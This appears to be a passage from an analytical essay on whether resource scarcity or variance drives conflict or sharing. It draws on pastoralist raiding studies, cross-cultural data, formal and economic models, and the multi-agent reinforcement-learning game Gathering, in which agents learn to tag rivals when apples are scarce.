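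A promise of relief should reduce fighting caused by fear, but fighting caused by hunger should fall only when the relief arrives. Jensen and colleagues came close to testing this using a drought insurance scheme that pays herders when a satellite measure of pasture falls below a set level. The scheme distributed discount vouchers at random, so who bought insurance depended partly on chance. This let the researchers estimate the effect of being insured separately from that of receiving a payment.

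In dry seasons, insurance payments reduced losses to raiders, but being insured had no separate effect. The payments helped most when pasture was poor, as expected if hunger drives raiding. In rainy seasons, only being insured had an effect, and it generally reduced losses, as the fear explanation would predict. But when rainy-season pasture was abundant, insured households lost animals more often. Jensen and colleagues suggest that insured herders may take bigger risks for bigger returns. If so, a guarantee against disaster could reduce conflict driven by fear but also cause conflict by encouraging risk-taking.

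These results are limited as evidence about aggression because the researchers recorded whether a household lost animals, not whether it attacked anyone. Insured families may have been safer only because they did not have to drive their herds onto contested land in a drought. The estimates are also imprecise. The estimated reduction in raiding losses, relative to uninsured households, was 113 percent overall and 175 percent in rainy seasons, although a risk can't fall by more than 100 percent. The directions of the effects are more believable than their sizes, but even the overall reduction was significant only at the 10 percent level.

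Conflict can also cause scarcity. Hendrickson, Mearns and Armon (1996), in *Livestock Raiding Among the Pastoral Turkana of Kenya*, criticise the idea that drought alone causes famine among the Turkana. Raids, especially the more predatory kind that has developed over time, help to break down herders' usual ways of coping. Rainfall data and satellite measures of pasture largely avoid this problem of reverse causation, as the 1992 disaster code did.

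### Where the raids happen

Adem and colleagues also mapped raids involving the Turkana on a grid of squares about 30 kilometres wide. Most Turkana attacks took place along the borders of their district, where rain is more reliable, and not towards the centre and north-east, where it is scarcest and most erratic. This pattern does not fit the idea that unpredictable rain makes people violent where it falls. The Turkana camp in the relatively safe centre during the wet season and have to move towards hostile neighbours when the pasture there gives out.

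People escape unreliable rain by moving to places where it is more reliable, so erratic rain in one place can lead to fighting in another. Someone who looked only at a map of the raids might wrongly conclude that reliable rain causes violence. In the north, however, groups attacked the Turkana in areas with highly variable rain. Those areas contain pockets of pasture that herders save for the dry season, so these attacks also took place around a refuge.

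The map also shows that scarcity and variance are closely related in nature. Wetter squares usually had more predictable rain, with a correlation of .749, partly because of how predictability was measured. The measure was the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of yearly rainfall divided by its average. If two places both have a standard deviation of 100 millimetres, but one averages 200 millimetres a year and the other 800, their coefficients are 0.5 and 0.125. The drier place counts as four times as variable even though its rainfall varies by the same number of millimetres. When an analyst uses this coefficient to compare variance with scarcity, the measure of variance therefore already partly reflects scarcity.

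### Larger areas and longer records

Recent comparisons of larger areas also link variable rain to conflict. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Ecological Threat Report 2025* (2025) finds that areas where wet and dry seasons are becoming more extreme have, on average, four times as many conflict deaths as areas where the contrast is shrinking. People can largely foresee a dry season, so a sharper contrast between seasons increases variance without necessarily making rain much less predictable. But the areas could differ in many other ways, including how well they are governed, so comparing their death rates can't show that the rain is responsible.

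Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* describes an analysis of armed conflicts from 1950 to 2023 that linked conflict to El Niño and the Indian Ocean Dipole, two recurring shifts in ocean temperature that change rainfall across much of the world. The risk rose especially when droughts in vulnerable regions passed critical thresholds. This suggests that severe shortage is the immediate cause, although a fluctuating climate causes the shortage. The analysis also shows that the reversed relationship in eastern Africa's states does not hold for states everywhere, since modern armed conflicts mostly take place within or between states.

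Historical records reach further back but are less detailed. Ember's lecture slides include a chart from Kang's study of early Korea that counts environmental stresses and wars in each century. Such totals can't separate scarcity from variance, because a century with many failed harvests was probably both poorer and less stable than one with few. They also don't show whether each war began before, during or long after a bad harvest.

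### Loyalty without hostility

Food disasters might lead to war by making people more loyal to their own group and more hostile to others. Cashdan found only the first of these effects for famine. The finding rests on the Embers' codes and also on independent ratings by another researcher, Dirks, of how often the living members of each society had experienced famine. Dirks's ratings correlated with ethnic loyalty at .37 in all societies and at .63 in unpacified ones. Routine shortage had no such relationship. For example, chronic food problems correlated with the same measure of loyalty at only .07.

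Loyalty and hostility were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −.06 in one researcher's ratings and −.01 in another's. Hostility to outsiders was instead associated with violence in general. On one measure, it correlated at .48 with war between communities of the same society, which loyalty to the wider ethnic group ought to discourage. Cashdan concludes that hostility probably reflects how violent a region is overall.

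Cashdan also tested the Embers' rating of natural disasters, which had been the best predictor of war in their 1992 study, and found no relationship with loyalty. Disasters therefore probably do not lead to war by increasing loyalty. The loyalty associated with famine may instead help people by making them more willing to feed one another.

### Sharing under the same threat

People can prepare for a failed harvest by fighting, but also by storing food or building relationships with others who will help them. Ringen (2019) reports that customs of sharing beyond the household are found throughout nonindustrial societies, and that a 2018 analysis by Ember and others linked these customs to occasional hazards that destroy food. The same hazards are associated with frequent war in nonstate societies.

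Skoggard, Ember and colleagues (2020), in *Resource Stress Predicts Changes in Religious Belief and Increases in Sharing Behavior*, examined why societies under more resource stress share more. They used 96 cultures from the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample and previously coded data on the sharing of food and labour. They tested whether hardship makes people share by leading them to believe in gods who punish the selfish. Societies under more resource stress did believe more in moralising gods, but none of the tested forms of belief in high gods significantly predicted sharing. Resource stress therefore appears to increase sharing directly.

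However, *Quantifying the relationship between food sharing practices and socio-ecological variables* compares 22 small-scale societies, 18 in the Americas and 4 in Siberia, and finds that ecology, geography and economy alone can't explain the differences in food sharing. It tried several statistical methods, including predictive models. The sample is small and comes from only two parts of the world, but the result suggests that local customs matter too. Hunter-gatherers in the central African forests get fairly reliable returns from hunting and gathering, yet they are as well known for sharing as those of the Kalahari Desert, which also suggests a role for custom.

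Townsend, Aktipis and Cronk (2021), in the magazine Anthropology News, argue that sharing depends on the pattern of scarcity. Sharing can increase when shortages are sporadic, unpredictable and unevenly spread, because those who have food today may need help tomorrow, but people can become selfish when scarcity is extreme, constant and widespread. Maasai herding partners, for instance, give each other livestock after a drought, disease or theft, without creating a debt. These partnerships are most useful when the two herds are unlikely to suffer at the same time.

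Accounts of the Ik of northern Uganda support both sides of this argument. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among them during a severe drought and famine in the mid-1960s, and in 1972 he described them as a loveless people whose culture had become selfish through chronic scarcity. Townsend spent all of 2016 and parts of the next two years with the Ik and found them hospitable and generous. They said they shared more when times were particularly hard. In experiments with money, they gave about as much to strangers as people in other societies did, and far more when told the stranger was needy and reminded of spirits that punish selfishness.

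Townsend and colleagues conclude that Turnbull mistook the behaviour of starving people for their culture. In the terms used earlier, he mistook a response to present conditions for a learned disposition. The Maasai went through a similar collapse in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when droughts and epidemics struck both people and livestock. Social relations broke down and war followed, but the sharing partnerships returned once conditions improved.

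Sharing can also give way to private saving. Maasai households that have joined the market economy depend less on herding, and they exchange fewer gifts and do less to rebuild other people's herds. Money is easy to save, so they can insure themselves. This resembles hoarding, and it weakens the shared insurance for everyone who still relies on it.

Sharing is an alternative to fighting because either can make up for the same loss. A family that expects help after a drought has less reason to take a neighbour's land in advance, and an attack destroys the trust that future help depends on. That could explain why droughts in Marsabit brought truces, and why the threat of disaster does not lead to war everywhere. It doesn't explain why food-destroying hazards are associated with both more war and more sharing in nonstate societies. Perhaps people share within their own group and fight outsiders,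 or share until a disaster strikes all their partners at once. The disaster ratings measure how often food was destroyed, but not whether neighbours lost theirs too.

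## Why variable supply could make fighting or sharing pay

Simple formal models show how the same kind of risk could encourage either fighting or sharing, and when variance should have no effect.

### When swings make no difference

Suppose two agents share a patch that delivers X units at each step. If they live in peace, each gets half. An agent that attacks gets 70 percent, but the fight costs it 1 unit, and it must decide before it sees what the patch delivers. Its expected gain from attacking is

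E[0.7X − 1 − 0.5X] = 0.2 E[X] − 1

Only the average supply appears in the result. If the patch always delivers 10 units, an attack gains 1 unit. If it delivers 20 or 0 by the toss of a fair coin, an attack gains 3 units on a full step and loses 1 on an empty one, which again averages 1. An agent that maximises expected reward, and whose reward is proportional to the food it gets, is therefore indifferent to a mean-preserving spread. Economists call such an agent risk-neutral. Ordinary reinforcement learners have this objective, so the default prediction is that variance alone won't change how much they fight. (Noisy rewards can still distort learning, which the models in this section ignore.)

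The indifference disappears if the agent can see the patch before it chooses. If the agent loses 1 unit of food by attacking, it now attacks only on full steps, so replacing the steady patch with the coin-toss patch halves the number of attacks. If it loses 3 units, the same replacement increases attacks. The agent never attacks on the steady patch, where it would gain only 2 units, but it attacks on full steps of the coin-toss patch, where it would gain 4. Variance can therefore raise or lower the rate of fighting even if the agent's attitude to risk stays the same. In both cases, fights over the coin-toss patch happen when food is plentiful, as the deadliest raids in Marsabit did.

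### Limits on what agents can gather

Now suppose that each agent can gather at most 6 units a step and that neither the agents nor the patch can store anything. Together the agents gather X or 12 units, whichever is smaller. If the patch supplies a steady 10 units, they eat all of it. From the coin-toss patch, they get 12 of the 20 units on a full step and nothing on an empty one, so they average only 6. Variance acts as scarcity because the agents can't gather enough on a full step to make up for an empty one. Small swings don't lower the average, since a patch that gives 12 or 8 units with equal probability still feeds the agents 10 on average.

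It would be natural to expect the agents to fight as if they were short of food. Whether they should depends on how much more an agent could gather without its rival:

| Supply per step | Average intake with a rival | Average intake without one | Gain from removing the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 14 or 6, by coin toss | 4.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 20 or 0, by coin toss | 3 | 3 | 0 |
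| Always 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The patch that gives 20 or 0 on a coin toss provides each agent with the same low average intake as the patch that always gives 6. Removing a rival from the steady patch doubles an agent's intake, but removing one from the variable patch doesn't change it, because at each step that patch has either more food than both agents can gather or none at all. Moderate swings do strengthen the motive to fight, because the lean steps still have food worth taking.

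If learners face these limits, aggression should rise and then fall as the swings widen. Foreseeing the swings would not raise average intake, but it would let agents save their attacks for lean steps. The prediction for the widest swings depends on the ban on storage. If the limit were only on eating, and agents could carry off and keep whatever they found, a full patch would be worth hoarding and agents would again have a reason to drive rivals away.

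### Needing enough to survive

The indifference also disappears if agents die when they get too little food. Suppose each agent needs 5 units of food a step, owns one patch and cannot store food. It can live off its own patch, pool the food from both patches and split it equally, or conquer the other patch and leave its rival with nothing. The table shows an agent's chance of surviving one step, assuming the two patches vary independently and ignoring any losses from fighting.

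| Each patch delivers | Average | Alone | Sharing | After a conquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 or 0, by coin toss | 10 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Always 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 one time in five, otherwise 0 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

With a steady supply of 10 units, no agent needs a second patch. With the coin-toss patches, an agent with only its own patch dies whenever that patch is empty, while an agent with access to both dies only if both are empty, which happens one time in four. A single full patch yields 20 units, enough to feed two agents. The advantage of access to both patches compounds, so over ten steps an agent has a 5.6 percent chance of surviving with both patches, compared with about 0.1 percent with only its own.

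Ember and Ember described this situation, in which land taken in advance insures against a disaster. Sharing protects an agent as well as conquering the other would, so an agent does better to share if fighting would harm it at all or it might lose. The advantage of sharing is larger for the pair together, since on average 1.5 agents survive a step if they share and 0.75 if one has conquered the other.

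Chronic shortage reverses this. If two patches always give 4 units each, the total is 8, but two agents need 10. If they share equally, both die, but if one takes both patches, it survives. The agents could draw lots for all 8 units, which would save one of them without a fight, but the loser would have to accept death. Unlike independent risk, chronic shortage can therefore be zero-sum, meaning that one side can gain only what the other loses. The last row of the table shows that low average supply alone isn't enough to make the situation zero-sum. If the same average of 4 arrives as an occasional 20, sharing helps again and conquest offers no more than sharing does.

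So a survival threshold gives no general reason to expect more fighting under variance than under scarcity. With such a threshold, learners on independently varying patches should come to share if their environment lets them, and learners on patches with a constant, slight shortage should come to fight. The threshold affects learning only if agents are rewarded for staying alive or lose future rewards when they die. The threshold also has to be close to the supply. If each agent needed only 3 units, two patches that always gave 4 each would keep everyone alive.

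Unpredictability matters here mainly when agents can store food. An agent without a store dies on the first empty step, even if it foresaw that step. An agent with a store can survive every empty step on a patch that alternates between food and no food, but if a coin toss decides whether each step has food, a store of fixed size will eventually run out. Until then, the agent can survive without sharing with a partner or conquering another patch.

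### Shared shocks and broken promises

A second patch improves the chance of survival only if the two patches can fail at different times. If the coin-toss patches have correlation ρ, both are empty with probability (1 + ρ)/4, so sharing and conquest both give a survival chance of 3/4 − ρ/4. When ρ reaches 1, as in a drought that covers the whole region, the chance falls to 1/2, the same as with one patch.

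A drought that leaves a little food gives agents more reason to fight. Suppose both patches give 16 units in a good step and 4 in a bad one, and their good and bad steps always coincide. The average is still 10. In a bad step the agents are in the same position as the chronically short pair, with 8 units between them when together they need 10. Sharing leaves the chance of survival at 1/2, and conquest raises it to 1. If the patches varied independently, sharing would raise the chance to 3/4, which narrows the advantage of conquest but doesn't remove it. The effect of variance depends on how widely a shock spreads and how much food it leaves.

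Sharing also depends on agents keeping their promises to help each other. Once the patches have delivered, an agent with 20 units will survive the step whether or not it shares. If it gives 10 to a neighbour with none, all it gets in return is the hope of help later. Its decision therefore depends on who gets the neighbour's patch if the neighbour starves. If the survivor can take it over, refusing to share gains it the patch without a fight. Its future chance of survival is then 3/4 a step whether or not it shares, and sharing would break down. If a newcomer that doesn't share takes the patch instead, an agent that breaks its promise has only its own patch to rely on, and its chance is 1/2 a step.

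If an agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it survives, discounted by γ, and survives each step with probability p, the expected value of its future rewards is pγ/(1 − pγ). For γ = 0.99, this is 2.88 with a partner and 0.98 alone, so breaking a promise and losing the partner lowers the value by 1.90. For γ = 0.5, the loss is only 0.27. A patient agent therefore has more reason to keep its promise, if breaking it ends the partnership. A learner whose policy has no memory can't tell whether its partner gave or refused last time, so it can't punish a refusal by withholding help.

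But patience also makes conquest more attractive to an agent without a partner. Taking the second patch improves its future by the same 1.90. McBride, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, and a co-author found a similar result in a model of adversaries who cannot enforce long-term agreements about arms. They may fight even though a settlement would leave both better off, because only victory brings lasting supremacy. War becomes more likely as incomes fall, as fighting becomes less destructive and as the adversaries give more weight to the future. Raising a learner's discount factor could therefore make it more warlike unless it can punish broken promises, in which case it could become more cooperative.

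Another drawback of independent luck is that it makes one side temporarily stronger. In many models of conflict, the chance of winning rises with the resources that each side commits. If the chance is proportional to those resources, an agent that commits 15 units against 5 wins three times out of four. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a rule of this kind in a simulation of 10,000 players on a grid, each of whom cooperated, exploited cooperators or fought. Fights only moved wealth from loser to winner, so total wealth dwindled without cooperators to produce more. Fighters survived alongside cooperators only when players staked a large enough part of their resources on each contest. The simulation varied that stake and the temptation to exploit others, but not the supply, so it doesn't show whether swings in supply would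 favour fighters. It does show why the survival model overstates the case for sharing, since a neighbour is easiest to rob when it most needs help.

### Bad years and bad decades

Fighting takes time that people or agents could spend producing food, so they give up less by fighting when incomes are low. *Economic Shocks and Civil War* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2009) shows that this doesn't explain why poor countries have more civil wars, because the winner also gains less in a permanently poor country. A temporary fall in income can start a war because it reduces what people give up by fighting now without reducing what the winner gains in the future.

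In a simplified version of their model, two groups each produce y this year. A group that attacks wins with probability P and takes everything, the loser gets nothing, and the war destroys a fraction c of the year's output. Peace is worth y + γV(peace), where V(peace) is the value of all later years if peace lasts. Attacking is worth P[2y(1 − c) + γV(win)], where V(win) is the value of those years to a victor who owns everything. Peace holds if

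y[1 − 2P(1 − c)] ≥ γ[P × V(win) − V(peace)]

The left side is what an attacker gives up this year, and the right side is what it can expect to gain later. This year's output affects only the left side, so if the right side is positive, a bad enough year always leads to war.

Suppose each group normally produces 100 a year, with P = 0.55, c = 0.5 and γ = 0.8. The future is then worth 500 to each group in peace and 1,000 to a victor.

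| Output of each group | Value of peace | Value of attacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 every year | 500 | 495 | Peace |
| 80 this year, then 100 | 480 | 484 | War |
| 80 every year | 400 | 396 | Peace |

The one-year fall takes 20 from a peaceful group but only 11 from an attacker, because the attacker expected to get just 55 percent of the output that survived the war. The permanent fall reduces every entry by a fifth, so it doesn't change which choice is better. If a coin toss set output at 80 or 120 each year, the average would still be 100, but the groups would fight in the first poor year. The danger is greater than these figures suggest, because groups that expected war in the next bad year would value peace less.

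The groups in this model maximise expected output, and neither hunger nor risk aversion plays a part. Variance matters because they see what kind of year it is before they choose, and because fighting loses them part of that year's output. A bad year would reduce the output lost to fighting just as much if everyone had foreseen it, so the model links war to temporary shortage rather than to unpredictability.

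Fear of being attacked makes war more likely in a bad year. In the 2009 model, conflict becomes more likely when each group has only imperfect private information about the state of the economy. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) explain why in *Mutual fear and civil war*. A group that mobilises gives up peacetime income, but it can seize resources and protect itself from attack. To illustrate with the numbers above, suppose that a group caught unprepared wins with probability 0.45, and that if both attack, each wins half the time. In a normal year, a group should strike first only if it thinks the other is more than 10 percent likely to attack. If output falls to 90, which alone isn't enough to cause a war, that threshold drops to about 1 percent. The Embers treated disasters and mistrust as separate predictors of war, but in this example each strengthens the other's effect.

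Learners should attack on lean steps, as these groups do, if they have to stop foraging to fight and if winning gives them lasting control of a patch. They should attack on rich steps if an attack carries a fixed penalty and wins only a share of the current harvest, as in the first example of this section. Lasting control is worth little, however, if γ is close to 0, if the episode is about to end, or if a defeated rival soon returns.

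Evidence from real wars is mixed on whether temporary shortages start them. Ciccone (2013), in *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict*, tested the idea with data from sub-Saharan Africa. Rainfall shocks there are temporary because a dry year does little to predict the next, and the effect on national income disappears within two years. Contrary to the model's prediction, a 1 percent fall in rainfall reduced the risk of civil conflict two years later by 0.12 to 0.16 percentage points.

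Other economists had earlier linked bad shocks to more conflict in the same data. They used the change in rainfall from year to year, which doesn't distinguish good years from recoveries. If rainfall goes from 100 to 50 and back to 100, it doubles in the last year, even though that year is only normal. A link between conflict and low rainfall growth can therefore mean that conflict follows a return to normal after a wet year.

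Harvests provide a different test, because they raise the demand for labour briefly and on a known schedule. Guardado and Pennings (2025), in *The seasonality of conflict*, found that the start of the harvest reduces insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, Iraq and Pakistan by 6 to 21 percent. That fits the idea that people fight less when they can earn more by working. Guardado and Pennings (2016), in *The Seasonality of Conflict*, an early draft of that paper, add a second reason why lasting changes have less effect. In one of their models, people fight for a cause and not for loot. A permanent rise in wages means they give up more income for each hour they fight, but it also makes them richer and so less in need of the extra pay. With a standard (logarithmic) measure of how much people value extra consumption, the two effects cancel out. A rise that lasts one season leaves people hardly any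 richer, so they fight less.

Harvests don't always reduce conflict. Sydney Business Insights' *Harvest season is also peak time for conflict in rural societies* describes an analysis of more than 70,000 incidents of conflict and unrest in Southeast Asia between 2010 and 2022. In rice-growing areas, violent attacks were 12 percent more likely during the harvest season, compared with the rest of the region and the rest of the year. A stored crop is easy to steal, so a harvest increases what fighters can win as well as what they lose by fighting. The model of temporary shocks depends on the prize outlasting the shock, so it fails where the prize is the season's own crop.

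### Pooling a stock that grows

The models so far treat each delivery of food as separate from the last. But the size of a herd or seed store next year depends on what survived this year, so gains and losses compound. Variance is then harmful even without a survival threshold or a limit on gathering.

Suppose a coin toss multiplies a stock by 1.45 or 0.65 at each step. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the expected stock grows by 5 percent a step. But one good step and one bad step together multiply the stock by 1.45 × 0.65, or about 0.94. Over a long run, an owner gets about as many good steps as bad ones, so the stock shrinks by roughly 3 percent a step. The expected value keeps growing only because a few very lucky owners end up with huge stocks.

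Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, use a continuous version of this process. Over a short time Δt, an agent's stock x changes by

Δx = x(mΔt + sξ√Δt)

where m is the average growth rate, s is the size of the fluctuations, and ξ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. To find the growth rate over a long time, take the logarithm of the stock, which turns multiplication into addition. For a small change u, ln(1 + u) is approximately u − u²/2. The average of u is mΔt, and the average of u² is close to s²Δt. The logarithm therefore grows on average by (m − s²/2)Δt, and the long-run growth rate of an agent alone is

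m − s²/2

Now let N agents pool their stocks after every step and divide them equally. Each then experiences the average of N independent fluctuations, and the variance of that average is s²/N. Putting s²/N in place of s² gives

m − s²/(2N)

With m = 0.05 and s = 0.4, which match the coin toss above, a lone agent has a growth rate of 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03. Two agents that pool grow at 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01. After 100 units of time, a lone agent's stock has typically fallen to 5 percent of its starting size, while the stock of an agent in a pair has typically grown to 2.7 times its starting size. Four agents that pool grow at 0.03, and no group can exceed 0.05, however large it is.

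The benefit of pooling over going alone is (s²/2)(1 − 1/N). In this model, a mean-preserving spread therefore always makes sharing more valuable, while scarcity, meaning a lower m, has no effect on its value. This is nearly the opposite of the Embers' prediction about war.

Correlated luck weakens the effect, as it did for survival. If the two fluctuations have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is s²(1 + ρ)/2, and the pair grows at m − s²(1 + ρ)/4. When ρ is 1, this is the same rate as without pooling. With the same numbers as before, the pair's stock grows only if ρ is below 0.25.

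Agents may also differ in ability. Peters and Adamou show that when two agents have fluctuations of equal size s, the faster grower should share with the slower one if their average growth rates differ by less than s²/2. With s = 0.4, sharing benefits the faster grower up to a difference of 0.08, but with s = 0.1 only up to 0.005. Higher variance therefore makes it worthwhile to share with weaker partners. *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments* (Stojkoski, Karbevski and colleagues, 2019) extends the model to networks in which agents share only with their neighbours. When agents are alike, pooling always does better than acting alone. When they differ, universal pooling is stable only if the pooled resources grow faster than the best agent's would alone. Otherwise, the population can split into separate groups of cooperators.

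These results generously assume that pooling loses no resources, that the agents are built to share equally, and that their stocks can grow without limit. Stocks can't grow without limit on a shared pasture or a patch with a fixed delivery. Peters and Adamou also leave out fighting, but a simple version is easy to add. Suppose two agents have equal stocks, an attacker wins with probability 0.55, and the winner takes everything. An attack multiplies the attacker's expected stock by 1.1, so an agent that maximises expected value should attack, but one that maximises long-run growth should not, because a single defeat would end its growth permanently.

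Ordinary reinforcement learners maximise expected value, which is a problem when reward dynamics are non-ergodic, meaning that the average over many parallel runs differs from the average over time in a single run. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) argues that conventional algorithms then learn policies that are not robust, and proposes transforming the rewards so that maximising their expected value also maximises long-run growth. For a stock that changes only by multiplication, the right transformation is the logarithm. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that learning a transformation from data requires a record of returns over a whole run, which suits only some algorithms. *Beyond expected value* (2025) instead estimates the growth rate from the observed rewards and adds it to the usual objective, with a weight that the designer chooses.

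The choice of reward should therefore decide whether learners pool. Suppose two partners each start a step with 100 units, and one ends it with 145 and the other with 65. Pooling gives each 105. If the lucky partner's reward is the size of its stock, leaving with 145 instead of pooling raises its expected stock at every later time by 38 percent, so it should leave however patient it is. If its reward is the change in the logarithm of its stock, leaving gains it ln(145/105), or 0.32, once, but lowers its expected reward by 0.04 at every later step. With a discount factor above about 0.9, the later losses outweigh the gain, so the partner should stay, provided that an agent that leaves can never rejoin the pair.

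A learner rewarded for the size of its stock may still not maximise expected value perfectly, because it has to estimate that value from experience. In the example with m = 0.05 and s = 0.4, the expected stock after 100 units of time is 148 times its starting size, but only about one run in 44 ends above that. A learner that has seen a few hundred runs will usually underestimate the expected value of going alone. Pooled runs vary less, so it will underestimate the value of pooling by less, and it might learn to pool even though its objective gives it no reason to.

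## Gathering, a game in which scarcity bred aggression

The models so far assume that agents already know what they would gain from a fight, but learning agents have to find out. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI company, published an experiment that researchers still reuse. They trained pairs of agents to collect apples and gave each agent a beam that could temporarily remove its rival from the game. The agents fired more when apples were scarce.

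### Apples and a beam

In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. A collected apple reappears after a fixed number of steps, called the respawn time. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits "tag" a rival, removing it from the map for a fixed number of steps. Tagging earns no reward, so an agent can gain from an attack only by collecting apples that its rival would have taken. The agents can't starve, store apples or give them away.

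An agent sees up to 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. At each step it moves in one of four directions, turns left or right, fires, or stands still. A deep Q-network makes the choice. This is a neural network that estimates, for each action a in an observed situation s, the discounted reward the agent can expect from then on, written Q(s, a). When the agent takes action a, receives reward r and finds itself in situation s′, training adjusts the estimate:

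Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets the size of the adjustment, γ is the discount factor (0.99 by default), and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Under this rule, a shot that earns nothing can become attractive to an agent. Collecting apples while the rival is gone raises the agent's value estimates for those situations. The higher estimates then raise the estimated value of the shot that removed the rival, and later that of taking aim.

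Each agent acts entirely at random at first. By the end of training it acts at random on one step in ten and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. The two agents learn independently. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so the 40 million steps of training amount to 40,000 episodes. The networks are tiny by today's standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units each, or about 34,000 parameters if the layers are fully connected.

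### Scarce apples and long removals

The experimenters varied the respawn time, which sets how scarce apples are, and the length of a removal. They call removal time the cost of conflict, but a longer removal harms only the victim and gives the attacker more time alone with the apples.

The researchers measured aggression as the rate of beam use while both agents were in play. Agents became highly aggressive when apples returned slowly or removed agents stayed out for a long time, and less aggressive when apples returned quickly or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When beam use changed later, it almost always rose.

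Leibo and colleagues say in one passage that either scarcity or long removals are enough for high aggression, and in another that it takes both. A rough calculation suggests that the combination matters. Suppose there are 10 apple sites, an agent can pick at most one apple every two steps, and tagging the rival takes 8 steps in which the attacker picks nothing. The table gives intake in apples per step and the net gain in apples from one tag.

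| Respawn time | Intake with a rival | Intake alone | Gain from a 5-step removal | Gain from a 25-step removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | −4 | −4 |
| 20 steps | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 4.25 |
| 40 steps | 0.125 | 0.25 | −0.38 | 2.13 |

With a 10-step respawn time, the agent can't pick apples any faster when its rival is gone, so tagging wastes time. When apples are scarcer, tagging is worthwhile if the rival stays away for longer than the attack took.

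In the last two rows, doubling the respawn time from 20 to 40 steps halves both what an attacker wins and what it gives up, so it doesn't change which choice is better. Chassang and Padró i Miquel found the same for permanent poverty in their model of civil war. Yet *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) plots beam use against scarcity and shows a steady rise. Part of that rise may occur because firing uses up a step but has no other penalty, so an agent in a bare patch gives up almost nothing by firing. A small penalty for each shot would help to separate this effect from a stronger motive to remove the rival.

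As with removal time in Gathering, agents in a much larger simulation attacked less when an attack did less to remove a competitor. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025), agents evolve instead of learning from rewards, and they can attack others and then eat what their victims carried. When the experimenters halved the damage from an attack, so that one blow no longer killed a healthy agent, attacks became rarer and less deadly, and the population grew. The experimenters also varied the supply of resources, but they recorded its effect on foraging and extinction, not on attacks.

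The journalist Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, objected that we learn nothing from Gathering, because people who don't want agents to shoot shouldn't give them guns. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the agents were naturally violent, but it doesn't explain why agents with the same beam fired less when apples were plentiful. The objection is stronger when applied to the agents' limited options in a shortage. They had no way to store food, trade or help a partner, as Maasai herders do after a drought, so Gathering can't show whether scarcity would lead learners to fight if they had those options.

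### A payoff matrix from trained agents

To find out whether Gathering is a social dilemma, the experimenters had to estimate the four payoffs R, P, S and T from play, because the game doesn't list them as a simple matrix game does. They used policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. For each combination of respawn time and removal time, they matched cooperators and defectors in every pairing, ran whole episodes, and averaged the rewards until the averages settled.

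Suppose, with invented numbers, that two cooperators collect 100 apples each (R = 100) and two defectors collect 70 each (P = 70). When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector collects 150 (T = 150) and the cooperator collects 30 (S = 30). These payoffs satisfy all the conditions for a dilemma, with both greed (150 > 100) and fear (70 > 30), so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Most of the settings that turned out to be dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

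Greed motivates defection because a defector that tags a peaceful rival gets the apples to itself. Fear does too, because a peaceful agent never gets time alone with the apples when it faces a defector, while two defectors tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some.

The remaining condition, 2R > T + S, holds only if attacking a peaceful agent reduces the total harvest. In the example, the total falls only from 200 to 180, because tagging mostly transfers apples from one agent to the other. The pair loses only the apples that would have grown if someone had picked the ripe ones sooner, which is very few where one agent can easily keep up with the supply.

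These matrices may exaggerate the dilemma. The peaceful policies came from settings where a tag did little harm, so those agents had little reason to learn to dodge. A peaceful agent with experience of attackers might lose fewer apples to them, which would raise S and lower T.

The team also put frozen policies into settings with a different supply of apples, as one would to test for a learned disposition, but used these matches only to measure rewards. Counting shots in the same matches would show whether agents trained in scarcity keep attacking when apples are plentiful.

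### Patience, experience and network size

In a third experiment, the team changed the learners instead of the game. Agents with a higher discount factor attacked more, because the benefit of a tag comes later, as extra apples. But when apples were very abundant, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

Agents were less aggressive when their networks trained on a larger store of recent experience. The default store held 100,000 steps, or 100 episodes, and larger stores held up to a million steps. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience of a rival helps an agent more with dodging than with aiming.

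Larger networks made agents more aggressive, and the team's summary for general readers reports that this held at every level of scarcity. This is because attacking is harder to learn than gathering. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to tag the rival it has to track and hit a moving target. An agent whose network is too small to learn this gets no apples from shooting, so it has little incentive to keep doing it.

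In Wolfpack, the other game in the study, cooperation is the harder skill. Two "wolves" chase a prey, and when either touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Some pairs learned to meet first and hunt together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. The team measured defection by how often a wolf made the capture alone.

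| Change to the learner | Aggression in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| Larger store of experience | Less | Less |
| Larger network | More | Less |

Both games contain Prisoner's Dilemmas, so payoffs alone don't explain why network size has opposite effects in them. The games differ in how hard each strategy is to learn. In any test of scarcity or variance, agents may therefore stay peaceful in a harsh environment simply because they haven't learned to fight well.

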